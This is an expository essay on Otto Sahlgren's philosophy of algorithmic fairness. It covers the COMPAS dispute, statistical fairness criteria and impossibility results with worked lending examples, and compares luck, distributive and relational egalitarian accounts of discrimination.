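# Otto Sahlgren on egalitarian justice and algorithmic fairness

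## The fairness dispute that Sahlgren entered

Otto Sahlgren is a philosopher at Tampere University in Finland. He works on algorithmic fairness, the study of when a computer system that scores, ranks or selects people treats them fairly. Banks use such systems to grade loan applicants, employers use them to sort job applications, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The systems learn from records of past cases in unequal societies. Most of Sahlgren's work is about what fairness requires of predictions made under those conditions.

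Tampere University describes his doctoral project as a normative account of algorithmic fairness (an account of what people ought to do, not only of what they can measure) for "non-ideal conditions and conditions of structural inequality". Tampere University's *Philosophy* page, which carries the seminar programme for 2026–27, still gives his position as doctoral researcher, although parts of that page look several years old and its separate staff list omits him. His main texts on fairness and discrimination are these:

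- March 2020: *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, a master's thesis in philosophy, on whether disrespect explains what is wrong with discriminatory algorithms.
- September 2021: *Constructing algorithmic impacts on equality*, a second master's thesis, in educational studies, on fairness and accountability in data-driven education.
- July 2022: *What's (Not) Ideal about Fair Machine Learning?*, a one-page conference abstract that links criticism of the field to a debate about method in political philosophy.
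- 2023: *Using Fairness Metrics as Decision-Making Procedures*, a workshop paper.
- July 2024: *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, a workshop paper that outlines six ways to study fairness in machine learning under unjust conditions.
- December 2024: *What’s Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?*, a journal article on whether fairness is feasible.

### From data to decision

A lender builds a predictive model from records of its past borrowers, which include facts such as income, debts and missed payments, and whether each borrower repaid. A learning algorithm gradually adjusts the numbers in a general formula until its outputs come close to the recorded outcomes. The developers then test the formula on cases they held back from training. If it does well enough, the lender uses it to score new applicants and picks a threshold above which it grants the loan. The software may apply the threshold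 automatically, or a loan officer may see the score and decide.

This kind of training needs a label for every past case, and the label is often a stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about. A court wants to know who will commit another crime, but its records show whom the police arrested. Sahlgren quotes the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who calls arrests racially biased and otherwise a poor proxy for crime. Testing the model on held-back cases does not expose the problem, because those cases come from the same biased records. A model can therefore pass its accuracy test and still reproduce the flaws in past decisions.

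### The quarrel over COMPAS

This became a public argument in 2016 because of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a risk assessment tool from the American company Northpointe, later Equivant. Northpointe did not publish how it calculated the scores, but *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, reported that they derive from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. None of the questions asks about race, but some ask whether a parent ever went to jail and how many friends use illegal drugs. One of the company's founders told the reporters that leaving out items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, would make the scores less accurate.

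The scores affected sentencing. In one Wisconsin case, the prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail under a plea deal, but the judge looked at the defendant's scores, overturned the deal and imposed two years in state prison. He later cut the sentence to 18 months, which he thought he would probably have given without COMPAS.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the analysts treated any score of 5 or more, the company's "medium" and "high" bands, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The false positive rate is then the share of people with no new arrest who had scored 5 or more, and the false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who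 had scored 4 or less.

Sahlgren reports in his 2020 thesis that the false positive rate was 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, while the false negative rate was 28.0% for Black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants. COMPAS's errors therefore tended to overstate the risk for Black defendants and understate it for white defendants. Even with a stricter cut-off that counted only the "high" band, ProPublica found Black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to receive a false high-risk rating.

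Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion of racial bias. Sahlgren recounts the company's defence that COMPAS is calibrated across groups, meaning that defendants with the same risk estimate are about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. A judge can therefore interpret a score of 7 the same way for every defendant. ProPublica's own counts roughly support this. Among people with a higher-risk score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again.

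Both sides could be right about the same scores partly because the groups had different base rates, that is, different shares of people who really had the predicted trait. ProPublica's published counts imply that about 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were arrested again within two years, but these figures are too high. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found a data-processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate to 45.1%, whereas a simple correction gives 36.2%. The error also affected the percentages used in the calibration defence, such as the 63% and 59%. It barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity at the centre of the original story remains.

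### Three criteria

*Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) compares three statistical criteria of fairness, each of which concerns the relation between a person's group, the model's prediction and the actual outcome.

Statistical parity, also called independence, requires that each group receive favourable decisions at the same rate, regardless of actual outcomes. Separation requires that predictions not depend on group among people with the same actual outcome, so the groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Sufficiency requires that actual outcomes not depend on group among people who get the same prediction, so a label such as "high risk" is equally likely to be correct in each group. (Sufficiency is unrelated to sufficientarianism, the view in political philosophy that what matters is that everyone has enough.) Calibration is closely related to sufficiency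 and applies to scores. Its stronger form also requires scores to match actual frequencies, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the trait.

ProPublica complained that COMPAS violates separation. Northpointe answered, in effect, that it satisfies sufficiency. Neither side put much weight on statistical parity, which COMPAS also fails. By ProPublica's counts, 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants got a higher-risk score.

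Terms are used inconsistently in this literature, including in Sahlgren's texts. In the 2020 thesis, "predictive parity" means that a positive prediction is right equally often in each group, which is one half of sufficiency. *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* uses the same term for a formula that equalizes true positive rates, which is one half of separation.

### Why the criteria collide

Take one lender and two groups of 100 applicants. In group A, 50 people would repay a loan. In group B, 20 would. The lender's model is decent but imperfect, and equally so for both groups: it approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of the people who would not. (A positive prediction is good news here, whereas in COMPAS it is bad news. The arithmetic is the same.)

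| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would not repay | 50 | 80 |
| Approved, would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, would not repay | 10 | 16 |
| All approved | 50 | 32 |
| Share of approved who repay | 80% | 50% |

Separation holds because applicants who would repay are equally likely to get a loan in either group, and so are applicants who would not. Statistical parity fails because A gets 50 approvals and B gets 32. Sufficiency also fails, since approved applicants have an 80% chance of repaying in A but only a 50% chance in B.

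The general formula shows where the gap comes from. Let p be the base rate, here the share of a group that would repay. Let TPR be the true positive rate, the share of would-be repayers whom the model approves, and FPR the false positive rate, the share of the others whom it approves. Then

share of approved who repay = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

The numerator is the share of the whole group that is approved and repays. The denominator adds the share that is approved and does not repay. The result is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%, for A and 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), or 50%, for B. Separation requires TPR and FPR to be the same in both groups, so the results differ only because p does. An approval from this model multiplies anyone's odds of repaying by four (80% divided by 20%), so the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1 in group A and from 1:4 to 1:1 in group B.

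The same formula applies to COMPAS. Suppose it had made errors about Black defendants at the same rates as about white defendants, with the base rates in ProPublica's counts unchanged. Then about 70% of the Black defendants with a higher-risk score would have been arrested again, against 59% of the white ones, so the same score would have meant a different likelihood of rearrest for each group.

The lender could instead try to preserve sufficiency. In group A, 80% of the approved and 20% of the refused would repay. To match both rates in B, where only 20 people in 100 would repay, without changing its decisions in A, the lender would have to approve nobody in B. If it approved any group with an 80% repayment rate while 20% of the refused would repay, B would need more than 20 repayers. Sufficiency then holds only trivially, and 20 people who would have repaid go without a loan. *Algorithmic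 Fairness in Education* warns that sufficiency may offer only a weak guarantee of fairness, and this is an extreme case. A lender with perfect foresight would satisfy both separation and sufficiency but violate statistical parity, because it would approve 50 people in A and 20 in B.

Several proofs, known together as the impossibility results, show that the conflict is general. The best known, by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in 2016, considers three conditions on scores: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the trait, and the same average score in both groups for people who lack it. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes that all three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly, possibilities it calls "two very different utopias". A related proof, for separation and sufficiency,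 allows one more exception, a group in which some outcome never occurs. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility* (2025), a reply to Sahlgren, Erman, Furendal and Möller write that these two criteria clash whenever prediction is imperfect and base rates are unequal, which seems to be the case in most realistic applications.

This was the situation with COMPAS. The thesis cites a 2018 experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which COMPAS was correct 65.2% of the time, and people who saw only seven facts about each defendant were correct 62.8% of the time. Neither was close to perfect. Sahlgren did not consider whether a society could bring base rates together over time until his later work.

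### Three views of equality

The proofs show that a lender or a court will usually have to give something up, but neither the proofs nor more statistics will settle what it should give up. Sahlgren adopts a suggestion from Reuben Binns, a researcher who brought political philosophy into the field, that "fairness" in machine learning is a placeholder for a variety of egalitarian ideas. Sahlgren's own reading of COMPAS, that the critics were really asking for redistribution, already relies on separating some of those ideas. Political philosophers have worked them out in much more detail.

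Distributive egalitarianism is the view that justice concerns how equally goods, opportunities or welfare are distributed among people. Its defenders disagree about which of these should be equal, a dispute known as "equality of what?"

Luck egalitarianism is the view that distributive inequalities are unjust when they come from luck rather than from people's responsible choices. On this view, someone who is poor because of a childhood illness has a stronger claim of justice than someone who gambled away a fortune, who may have none.

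Relational egalitarianism is the view that justice requires people to relate to one another as equals, without domination or inferior status. On this view, a servant whom the master may humiliate or dismiss at will suffers an injustice even if the two earn the same.

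## 2020 and 2021: discrimination as disrespect

In his philosophy thesis of March 2020, Sahlgren approached algorithms through the ethics of discrimination. Philosophers often use "discrimination" in a neutral sense, for treating people differently because of some trait in a way that leaves some of them worse off. Every model that sorts people discriminates in this sense. Sahlgren takes most of his account of which cases are wrong, and why, from Benjamin Eidelson, whose 2015 book *Discrimination and Disrespect* traces the central wrong to a lack of respect for persons.

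### Eidelson's theory

Eidelson holds that discrimination is wrong in itself when a decision-maker fails to give someone's standing as a person its proper weight, and would not fail someone else in the same way. That standing has two parts, equal value and autonomy. To respect a person's equal value, the decision-maker must make a serious effort to find out what their interests are, and count them as heavily as anyone else's unless there is good reason not to. Respecting their autonomy involves two conditions. The Character Condition requires the decision-maker to give reasonable weight to available and relevant evidence of how the person has shaped their own life. The Agency Condition requires that judgements about the person's choices not belittle their capacity to choose.

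An employer who rejects a former prisoner solely because of his criminal record, ignoring evidence that he has reformed, breaks the Character Condition. A manager who thinks that emotion drives women but not men breaks the Agency Condition. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen pointed out that the theory doesn't cover an employer who gives enough weight to the evidence about each of two candidates but more weight to the evidence about one of them. Sahlgren covers this case by adding an Equal Autonomy Condition, which requires the decision-maker to satisfy the other two conditions equally for everyone.

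The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues that automatic sorting by category makes people interchangeable, so algorithms might seem to break these conditions by design. In her example, an automated system penalizes a driver for speeding to a hospital, where a human might excuse it. Sahlgren agrees that algorithms cannot widen the set of facts they use when a case calls for it. But the Character Condition covers only reasonably available evidence, so developers who tried and failed to get better data may not have broken it. He adds that even if reducing every defendant to a score, as COMPAS does, is disrespectful, it need not disrespect some defendants more than others, as wrongful discrimination requires. This last reply works only if the model captures each group in similar detail.

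Eidelson's test also concerns how a decision-maker deliberates, which raises the question of whether software can show disrespect. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) argue that AI systems are not moral agents and cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone. They add that "ought-to-be norms" still apply to these systems, and that designers, users and other responsible people have the corresponding duties.

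### Did COMPAS treat defendants equally?

Many critics hold that algorithmic discrimination is wrong because it is unfair. Sahlgren takes unfairness to mean unequal treatment or unjustified partiality. On this definition, he thinks Northpointe had a good answer to ProPublica, because COMPAS was calibrated and applied the same cut-offs to everyone. Equal treatment does not make COMPAS a good tool, since a doctor who diagnosed every patient by flipping a coin would also treat them equally.

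Because base rates differ, equalizing error rates would require different cut-offs for Black and white defendants. Sahlgren regards this as unequal treatment to correct past wrongs, which the legal scholar Anupam Chander calls "algorithmic affirmative action". He therefore interprets ProPublica's charge of unfairness as "a disguised demand for redistributive justice". He accepts that such a demand may be just, but warns that it can conflict with public safety, because equalizing the error rates would make the tool miss more people who go on to reoffend.

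A single cut-off guarantees that people with the same score get the same decision, while calibration guarantees that the same score corresponds to the same risk across groups. Sahlgren does not distinguish the two, but one of his examples shows how they differ. Women usually reoffend violently less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that ignores gender can exaggerate women's risk. A court that used such a model could apply the same cut-off to everyone, but a given score would indicate a lower risk for women than for men.

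Even together, calibration and a common cut-off do not guarantee equal treatment. Suppose the lender again has 100 applicants in each group, of whom 50 in A and 20 in B would repay. It studies the finances of everyone in A and gives half of them a score of 80% and the other half 20%. It gives everyone in B a score of 20% without looking at their finances. These scores can be perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 50 people with a score of 80% repay, as does one in five of those with a score of 20% in either group. But with a single cut-off at 50%, half of A gets a loan and nobody in B does. By Sahlgren's own Equal Autonomy Condition, this lender discriminates wrongfully because it considers evidence about individuals in A and ignores it in B. ProPublica did not accuse Northpointe of anything like this.

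Past injustice creates a more realistic problem when it distorts the records. Suppose half the people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, but the police catch 60% of the reoffenders in one and 40% in the other. The recorded rates are then 30% and 20%. A model with no other information can be perfectly calibrated to arrests by using these rates as its scores, and a cut-off of 25% will flag everyone in the first neighbourhood and nobody in the second, although people in both reoffend at the same rate. People who object to this are asking for equal treatment, not for redistribution. *What is Algorithmic Bias?*, Sahlgren's blog post for AI practitioners, attributes COMPAS's overestimates for Black defendants partly to their greater representation in arrest data, which he links to poverty and disproportionate policing. This explanation is in tension with his earlier view that the company was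 right about equal treatment.

His interpretation is most plausible when the records are accurate and injustice has made one group more likely to reoffend, for example by keeping it poor. A single cut-off then treats people with the same risk alike. But "redistributive" seems the wrong word for ProPublica's complaint about unequal error rates, because someone could object to how a tool spreads the harm from its mistakes without wanting to correct any past wrong.

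Sahlgren also points out that it is not unfair to direct preventive mental health services to the people most at risk, even if some groups then receive more of them. This is a good reason to think that different base rates do not by themselves make a policy unfair. But the example differs from court decisions, where a high risk score may lead to prison rather than help.

### Traits that people did not choose

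Reuben Binns suggested that COMPAS may be objectionable partly because it uses facts that defendants did not choose, such as belonging to a family or neighbourhood with more crime. Sahlgren follows Eidelson in rejecting the general principle behind this, that discrimination is wrong when it relies on traits people are not responsible for.

Whether people chose a trait does not settle whether they can object to being treated differently because of it. Few object to a minimum voting age or a height limit on a fairground ride, although people do not choose their age or height. Someone whose chosen clothes happen to match the stereotype of a shoplifter can still complain if shops search them repeatedly. Eidelson's explanation is that being responsible for a trait differs from being responsible for the treatment it brings. A shopper who knows that certain clothes attract suspicion is responsible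 for the greater risk of a search, but not for the burden the shopkeeper imposes. Profilers also often keep their criteria secret, so people may not know which traits to avoid.

A related objection condemns discrimination based on traits that people cannot change. People may be responsible for something they cannot change, such as having missed a credit-card payment. Eidelson holds that the ability to change a trait makes a search fairer only if giving up the trait would burden the person less than the extra risk of being searched. A believer might lose far more by giving up religious dress than by submitting to searches.

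These cases refute a crude luck egalitarian account of discrimination, on which a decision is wrong exactly when it relies on an unchosen trait. A more careful luck egalitarian would look at the resulting disadvantage. Nearly everyone is below the voting age at first and above it later, so the voting age leaves hardly anyone worse off than others over a whole life. Missing a fairground ride is a small loss that safety can justify. The shopper chose a jacket but did not choose to live among suspicious shopkeepers, so the searches are largely bad luck, which a luck egalitarian can call unjust. Eidelson's distinction between the trait and the treatment supports this point.

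Luck egalitarians have a harder time defending the shopper who knows that the jacket will lead to searches and wears it anyway. They could reply that other people can wear what they like without being searched, so the shopper's options were already unequal. The objections are therefore strong against using choice of a trait as the test for wrongful discrimination, but weak against luck egalitarianism as a view about unequal advantages.

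### Harm and stigma

Sahlgren wants to explain why a decision that burdens one ethnic group can be wrong even when the data are accurate, the model is reliable and nobody involved shows disrespect. In such a case, the decision-maker could say that the result is nothing personal. Sahlgren also wants to explain why burdening an ethnic group seems worse than burdening a "synthetic" group, one that a model assembles from details such as phone brand and location data.

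Sahlgren relies on what Eidelson calls the Broad Harms Argument, which holds that such profiling is wrong when its harms outweigh its benefits. The harms include material losses, such as a refused loan, and the shame or fear of people who believe, rightly or wrongly, that they have been profiled. They also include growing distrust between groups and stigma, because other people may treat the statistics as proof of their prejudices. A police search based on race recalls a long history of abuse, so it tends to humiliate people more than other searches do. The search's demeaning social meaning matters here mainly because of the harm that follows. A decision based on which phone someone owns recalls no such history, so it usually does less harm. Luck egalitarians can count stigma as one more unchosen disadvantage, but he makes it central to the explanation.

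Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 2004 that racial profiling adds little harm of its own, because most of the hurt comes from the surrounding racism. Eidelson replies that ending the practice would still make the affected people's lives significantly better. The reply is convincing on this point, since a harm can depend on earlier injustice and still be large and avoidable.

Sahlgren's main example is predictive policing, in which software predicts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. He cites a report that burglaries fell by 11% and robberies by 27% in Santa Cruz, California, after the police adopted the PredPol system, though he adds that studies of such tools are often inconclusive. As evidence of harm, he cites a 2013 survey by the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group in Los Angeles. Of 278 respondents, 180 said that people could not trust the city's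 police at all, and 207 of 289 felt that law enforcement profiled them at least sometimes. He admits that the survey was not peer-reviewed and does not explain its methods thoroughly. It also covers people's experience of policing in general, so it cannot show how much harm the algorithms add. Risse and Zeckhauser think this added harm is small, and Sahlgren never estimates it. He concludes only that such systems *may* be wrong, depending on the context.

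The same model can do more or less harm depending on its use. Sahlgren endorses a proposal by the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson to use crime predictions to find people who need education, jobs or mental health services. Such a programme might also stigmatize people, but its overall effects would probably be better than those of more police searches.

### The problem of secret profiling

Shame and stigma depend on what people believe, so they may never arise if the police profile people in complete secrecy. If the benefits of such profiling also outweigh its material harms, the Broad Harms Argument implies that it is morally neutral or even praiseworthy. Eidelson accepts this conclusion, but replies that real racial profiling would almost never stay secret and that transparency matters for other reasons, such as trust in government. Sahlgren finds this reply insufficient because algorithms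 make secrecy easier, and because a troubling implication can count against a moral theory even if the situation never occurs.

The philosopher Deborah Hellman holds that racial profiling is wrong even when it is secret. On her view, discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, and an act by someone with enough social power is demeaning when it would express a demeaning message if people knew about it. Sahlgren objects that it is unclear how an act can demean anyone if nobody interprets it. He also thinks Hellman cannot explain what is wrong with treating people with an odd number of siblings as inferior, since no social convention gives this a demeaning meaning. He prefers Eidelson's theory but calls it "not entirely satisfactory" on this point.

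Sahlgren may concede too much here. He expects the benefits to outweigh the material harms in most of these cases, because organizations adopt algorithms to save money. But the savings go to the organization, while the harms, such as refused loans and arrests, fall on the people it profiles. If a secret system refuses credit to one group year after year, the group becomes poorer whether or not it knows why. Anyone who cares about the distribution of such losses as well as their total can object without mentioning stigma.

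### Where fairness is less relevant

Sahlgren and Laitinen (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness and its Limits in Group-Formation*, consider algorithms that put together work teams or sort pupils by ability. Choosing a single team resembles hiring, so the usual statistical criteria apply. Dividing people among several teams raises further questions, such as whether the workloads are even and whether anyone would prefer another team's task. These standards have gaps, since an algorithm can make teams equally suited to their projects even when all of them are poorly suited. An algorithm that satisfies preferences may also overlook a senior colleague's prior claim, or grant someone's wish to work only with men.

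Sahlgren and Laitinen find fairness less relevant when people do not form a group by deliberate selection, or when other values take priority. People are usually born into a family and a state, and they hold that birthright settles this membership without any question of fairness. In other cases, rights override fairness. In Plato's *Republic*, the state raises children collectively and assigns them to the tasks that suit them best. Even if this arrangement produced the optimal result, it would violate parents' right to raise their children and everyone's right to choose a career. The authority to decide can also take priority. Soldiers must follow their captain's route even if they know a better one, though the captain still has reason to choose well.

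The claim about birthright is the most doubtful. Citizenship by birth gives some people far better prospects than others through no choice of their own, so a luck egalitarian would see it as a prime case for asking about fairness. The paper partly allows for this by accepting that people can judge how fair an existing group is, much as they can judge the beauty of a sunset that nobody designed.

### Fairness tests in schools

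In his 2021 thesis in educational studies, Sahlgren examines why schools might want to measure the fairness of their algorithms. Schools have to justify their decisions to the public, and a good result on a fairness test can help them do so. He argues that the choices behind these tests are never politically or ethically neutral, and that some can reproduce existing inequality and make it look legitimate.

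Suppose a school uses past grades to place pupils in higher or lower ability groups. To test the system, the school must decide which pupils to compare, which criterion to use and which differences to accept as legitimate. If it accepts differences in past grades, it holds pupils responsible for results that may partly reflect not having books or a quiet place to study. The test may also miss what happens after pupils are placed. If the lower groups get worse teaching, the system can place every pupil accurately and still contribute to inequality.

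In another blog post, *An Introduction to Fair Machine Learning (and its Limits)*, Sahlgren writes that "fairness is no math problem". Measurements can show that error rates differ between groups by 5, 10 or 20 per cent, but somebody has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. He still recommends the measurements as a way to find problems and manage risks.

The education work also casts doubt on Sahlgren's earlier interpretation of COMPAS. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell call some criteria "bias-preserving" because a model can satisfy them while carrying existing inequalities forward. Sahlgren applies the term to both calibration and equal error rates. In the original lender example, the error rates are equal, but group A still gets 50 loans and group B only 32. In 2020 he treated the demand for equal error rates as a call to redistribute and correct past wrongs.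 But equalizing error rates only distributes a model's mistakes more evenly and leaves the base rates unchanged. Someone who wanted redistribution would have more reason to ask for statistical parity or for changes outside the model.

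## What theories of equality require of a predictive model

Whether an egalitarian should ask the lender for statistical parity depends on the kind of equality they want, a choice Sahlgren leaves open in his texts. In 2020 he followed Eidelson in rejecting the view that discrimination is wrong whenever it relies on unchosen traits. In *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, he does not choose among the egalitarian ideas that "fairness" can cover. He adds that work on algorithmic fairness deals mainly with what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. Rawls's example is a criminal trial, which should convict all and only the guilty, though no procedure can guarantee this. A statistical criterion then regulates how an error-prone procedure may treat people, but it does not settle what they were owed before they applied, a question other writers have taken up.

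### Fairness as a placeholder

Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, arrived at the placeholder idea after considering other accounts of what makes discrimination wrong. Some philosophers locate the wrong in the decision-maker's attitudes, such as contempt or hostility, which a model cannot feel. Others object that generalizing fails to treat people as individuals. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer replied that even a good aptitude test generalizes, from test scores to performance at work. The objection may then be only that some generalizations are too crude. Binns thinks egalitarian norms offer a better basis for explaining the wrong.

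Egalitarians disagree about those norms, and the right one may vary with the setting. Many people think the best-qualified applicant should get a job, but reject any test for voters, even one open to everyone. Binns suggests that airport security could resemble voting, because searching one group more than others damages social solidarity even if base rates differ. He treats job interviews and insurance as economic settings, where equality of opportunity may be the better aim. Loans seem to belong in the same category.

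In 2019, Hoda Heidari and colleagues treated several statistical criteria as versions of equality of opportunity, each with its own assumption about which differences justify unequal results. Separation, for instance, suits someone who thinks that whether loan applicants repay or default is a legitimate reason to treat them differently.

A 2023 textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan distinguishes three views of equal opportunity. *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025) compares them with the statistical criteria. On the narrow view, people with similar qualifications should have similar chances, which fits calibration. On the broad view, people with the same ability and ambition should have equal prospects whatever their background. The textbook links this view to statistical parity but presents it mainly as a demand on schools and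 other basic institutions. On the textbook's own "middle" view, decision-makers should discount differences in qualifications that come from injustice. The textbook links this view to equal error rates, but the lender example casts doubt on that link.

### Luck and choice

Luck egalitarians would ask why 50 people in group A would repay and only 20 in group B. In one hypothetical case, both groups are equally careful with money, and the whole gap comes from things nobody in B chose, such as bad schools and insecure jobs. Each group then has 20 people who would repay in either group's circumstances, 30 who would repay only with A's advantages, and 50 who would default in both.

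In A, those 30 people would repay, so the model approves about 80% of them, or 24. In B, those 30 would default, so it approves about 20%, or 6. Separation holds, yet equally prudent people are four times as likely to get a loan in A as in B. Equal error rates do not correct for any of the injustice, because they are calculated from repayment outcomes that are taken as given.

Statistical parity fits this case better. If the lender gave equally prudent people equal chances, both groups would get the same number of loans. But equal numbers would not guarantee that the loans went to equally prudent people, and the 30 people in B would default. A luck egalitarian might prefer to help them with grants, a public loan guarantee or better schools.

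If the gap came entirely from free and informed choices, such as more gambling in B, luck egalitarians would not object to unequal approval rates. They could still object to the model's mistakes, because the model refuses 10 people in A and 4 in B who would have repaid, and these people lose out through no fault of their own. Equal error rates spread this bad luck proportionally across the groups but do not spare anyone from it.

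Real gaps usually reflect both luck and choice, which can be hard to tell apart. Kong recounts the textbook's discussion of a study of Uber drivers that attributed women's lower earnings to experience, speed and location rather than discrimination. According to the textbook, however, women may leave the platform because customers harass them, and may avoid lucrative routes because they feel unsafe. An apparent choice in the company's records may therefore be a response to unequal options.

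A lender's records have the same limits. Binns notes that training data usually lack the information needed to judge responsibility, such as people's life experience, relationships and economic circumstances. A luck egalitarian lender would also have to estimate what applicants would have done in different circumstances.

Even when someone clearly chose a risk, it may be unfair to hold them responsible for the result. Elizabeth Anderson, a relational egalitarian, objected that standard luck egalitarianism offers nothing to people who give up full-time work to care for a dependant. Someone who misses payments for that reason did choose the risk. Jens Damgaard Thaysen and Andreas Albertsen answer that people should bear responsibility for creating disadvantages, but not for how they distribute them. The carer only takes on a disadvantage that would otherwise fall on someone else. Binns extends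 this to people who stay in a high-crime neighbourhood to improve it, and whose address then counts against them in a risk score. This is a good answer, but it would require a lender to know why people made their choices as well as whether they made them.

### The worst off, and having enough

Some distributive theories depend more on how a loan affects the borrower. Suppose everyone in A starts with 10 units of wellbeing and everyone in B with 6. A repaid loan adds 3 units, a default takes away 2, and a refusal changes nothing. The lender currently approves 32 people in B. To match the 50 approvals in A, it would have to approve 18 of the 68 it refused. Only 4 of those 68 would repay, so if the lender picked the 18 at random, about 1 would repay and 17 would default.

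| Result in group B | No loans | 32 loans (current) | 50 loans (statistical parity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain or loss | 0 | +16 | −15 |
| Lowest individual position | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| People with at least 5 units | 100 | 84 | 67 |
| People with at least 8 units | 0 | 16 | 17 |

Egalitarians who want equal wellbeing would object that the current policy widens the gap between the groups. Group A gains 100 units from its 50 loans, while group B gains 16, even though the error rates are equal. The lender could narrow the gap by refusing everyone in A, but that would help nobody. This is known as the levelling-down objection, and it leads many philosophers to prioritise the worst off over equality itself.

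Maximin is the principle of choosing the policy under which the worst off do best. If "the worst off" means group B as a whole, maximin favors the current policy, and statistical parity leaves the group worse off than no loans at all. If it means whichever individual ends up lowest, the lender should refuse everyone in B, because some borrowers there will default and drop to 4. It could still lend in A, where a defaulter has 8. Few egalitarians would welcome a bank that lends only to the richer group. Rawls's version of the principle doesn't require this, since he meant it for a society's basic institutions and not for a single bank.

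The ranking also depends on how much a default harms the borrower. If the harm were only a tenth of a unit, the 18 extra loans would help group B slightly. The lender cannot learn the size of this harm from approval or error rates. Binns adds that most work on fair machine learning assumes that everyone values a given decision equally, which may be false.

For sufficientarians, the right number of loans in B depends on how much is enough. If 5 units is enough, everyone in B starts with enough and each default pushes someone below the line, so the lender should make no loans there. If people need 8 units, nobody in B has enough without a loan. A sufficientarian who only counts how many people reach the line would then prefer 50 loans to 32, since one more person reaches it, even though 17 others fall further short. One who cares about the size of the shortfall would disagree. None of the three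 statistical criteria measures whether people have enough or how far short they fall.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, say this mismatch arises because distributive theories concern individuals, whereas the usual fairness criteria compare groups. They propose two tests. One checks how closely a policy approximates the chosen distribution among individuals, since matching it exactly is unrealistic. The other compares groups to look for structural injustice, meaning lasting social arrangements that systematically disadvantage some groups.

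If 5 units is enough, the lender does fairly well on the individual test, because 184 of the 200 applicants have enough under the current policy. The group comparison shows that all 16 people who fall short are in B. Using group comparisons this way seems better than treating them as a whole theory of justice. The comparison doesn't prove injustice, though, because someone still has to explain why people in B started with less. The lender also has to compare how people fare after the decision, and a model with equal error rates can do badly on that comparison.

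Distributive tests can also miss violations of people's rights. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) points out that Rawls's theory of justice contains principles besides equality of opportunity. An automated system could satisfy some version of equal opportunity and still violate applicants' freedom of speech and association. For example, a lender that marked down every trade union member might violate their freedom of association even if it approved the two groups being compared at the same rate.

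### Relating as equals

Now suppose the base rates have converged and the lender approves both groups at the same rate, with the same error rates. It still requires only applicants from B to bring a guarantor from A. Everyone in B can find one, so nobody loses a loan because of the rule. The lender meets the usual criteria, but relational egalitarians would object that the rule makes people in B depend on the goodwill of people in A.

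Kong, a philosopher at Seoul National University, draws on Anderson's account of three kinds of hierarchy. In a hierarchy of esteem, public stereotypes mark a group as deserving contempt. In a hierarchy of standing, institutions give one group's interests more weight than another's. In a hierarchy of domination, superiors hold arbitrary and unaccountable power over others. The guarantor rule could involve all three.

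Kong's main argument against relying on distribution alone concerns representational harm, in which a system reinforces a group's subordination by how it portrays or classifies people. Translation software has often turned "She is a doctor" into "He is a doctor" when translating it into Turkish, which has gender-neutral pronouns, and back. In exploratory research, Kong's team asked language models from major South Korean companies for stories involving an unsolved murder, a Pakistani and a Canadian. The models consistently made the Pakistani the culprit. These outputs don't directly deny anyone a loan or a job.

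Kong, following the philosopher Erin Beeghly, holds that even an accurate stereotype can do harm by helping to keep a hierarchy in place. A lender that truthfully advertised group B's 20% repayment rate might brand the group's 20 reliable people as bad debtors. Sahlgren shares the concern about stigma, but his 2020 thesis treats it mainly as a harm to weigh against benefits, whereas relational egalitarians consider the inferior status itself an injustice.

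This difference helps with the problem of secret profiling, which Sahlgren could not fully solve. Even people who don't know about a system can be subject to power they cannot challenge, and secrecy makes this worse. A relational egalitarian can therefore condemn secret profiling as domination without showing that anyone feels humiliated.

Kong's claim that distributive theories cannot explain representational harm is weaker. A distributive egalitarian could treat respect as one more good that people should have equally. Binns notes that philosophers still dispute whether equal recognition and equal distribution are separate ideals. Some of Kong's examples also involve unequal distribution. Kong describes the poor performance of face recognition on Black women as erasing and demeaning them, but they also get a worse service. Kong accepts that distributive and representational harms overlap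 and wants a framework that includes both kinds of equality.

Kong also sets aside errors unrelated to social hierarchy, such as an insurer's false belief that drivers of red cars have more costly accidents, and sees them as mainly an economic problem. A luck egalitarian could reasonably disagree, since a careful driver who overpays because of the insurer's mistake has suffered an undeserved loss.

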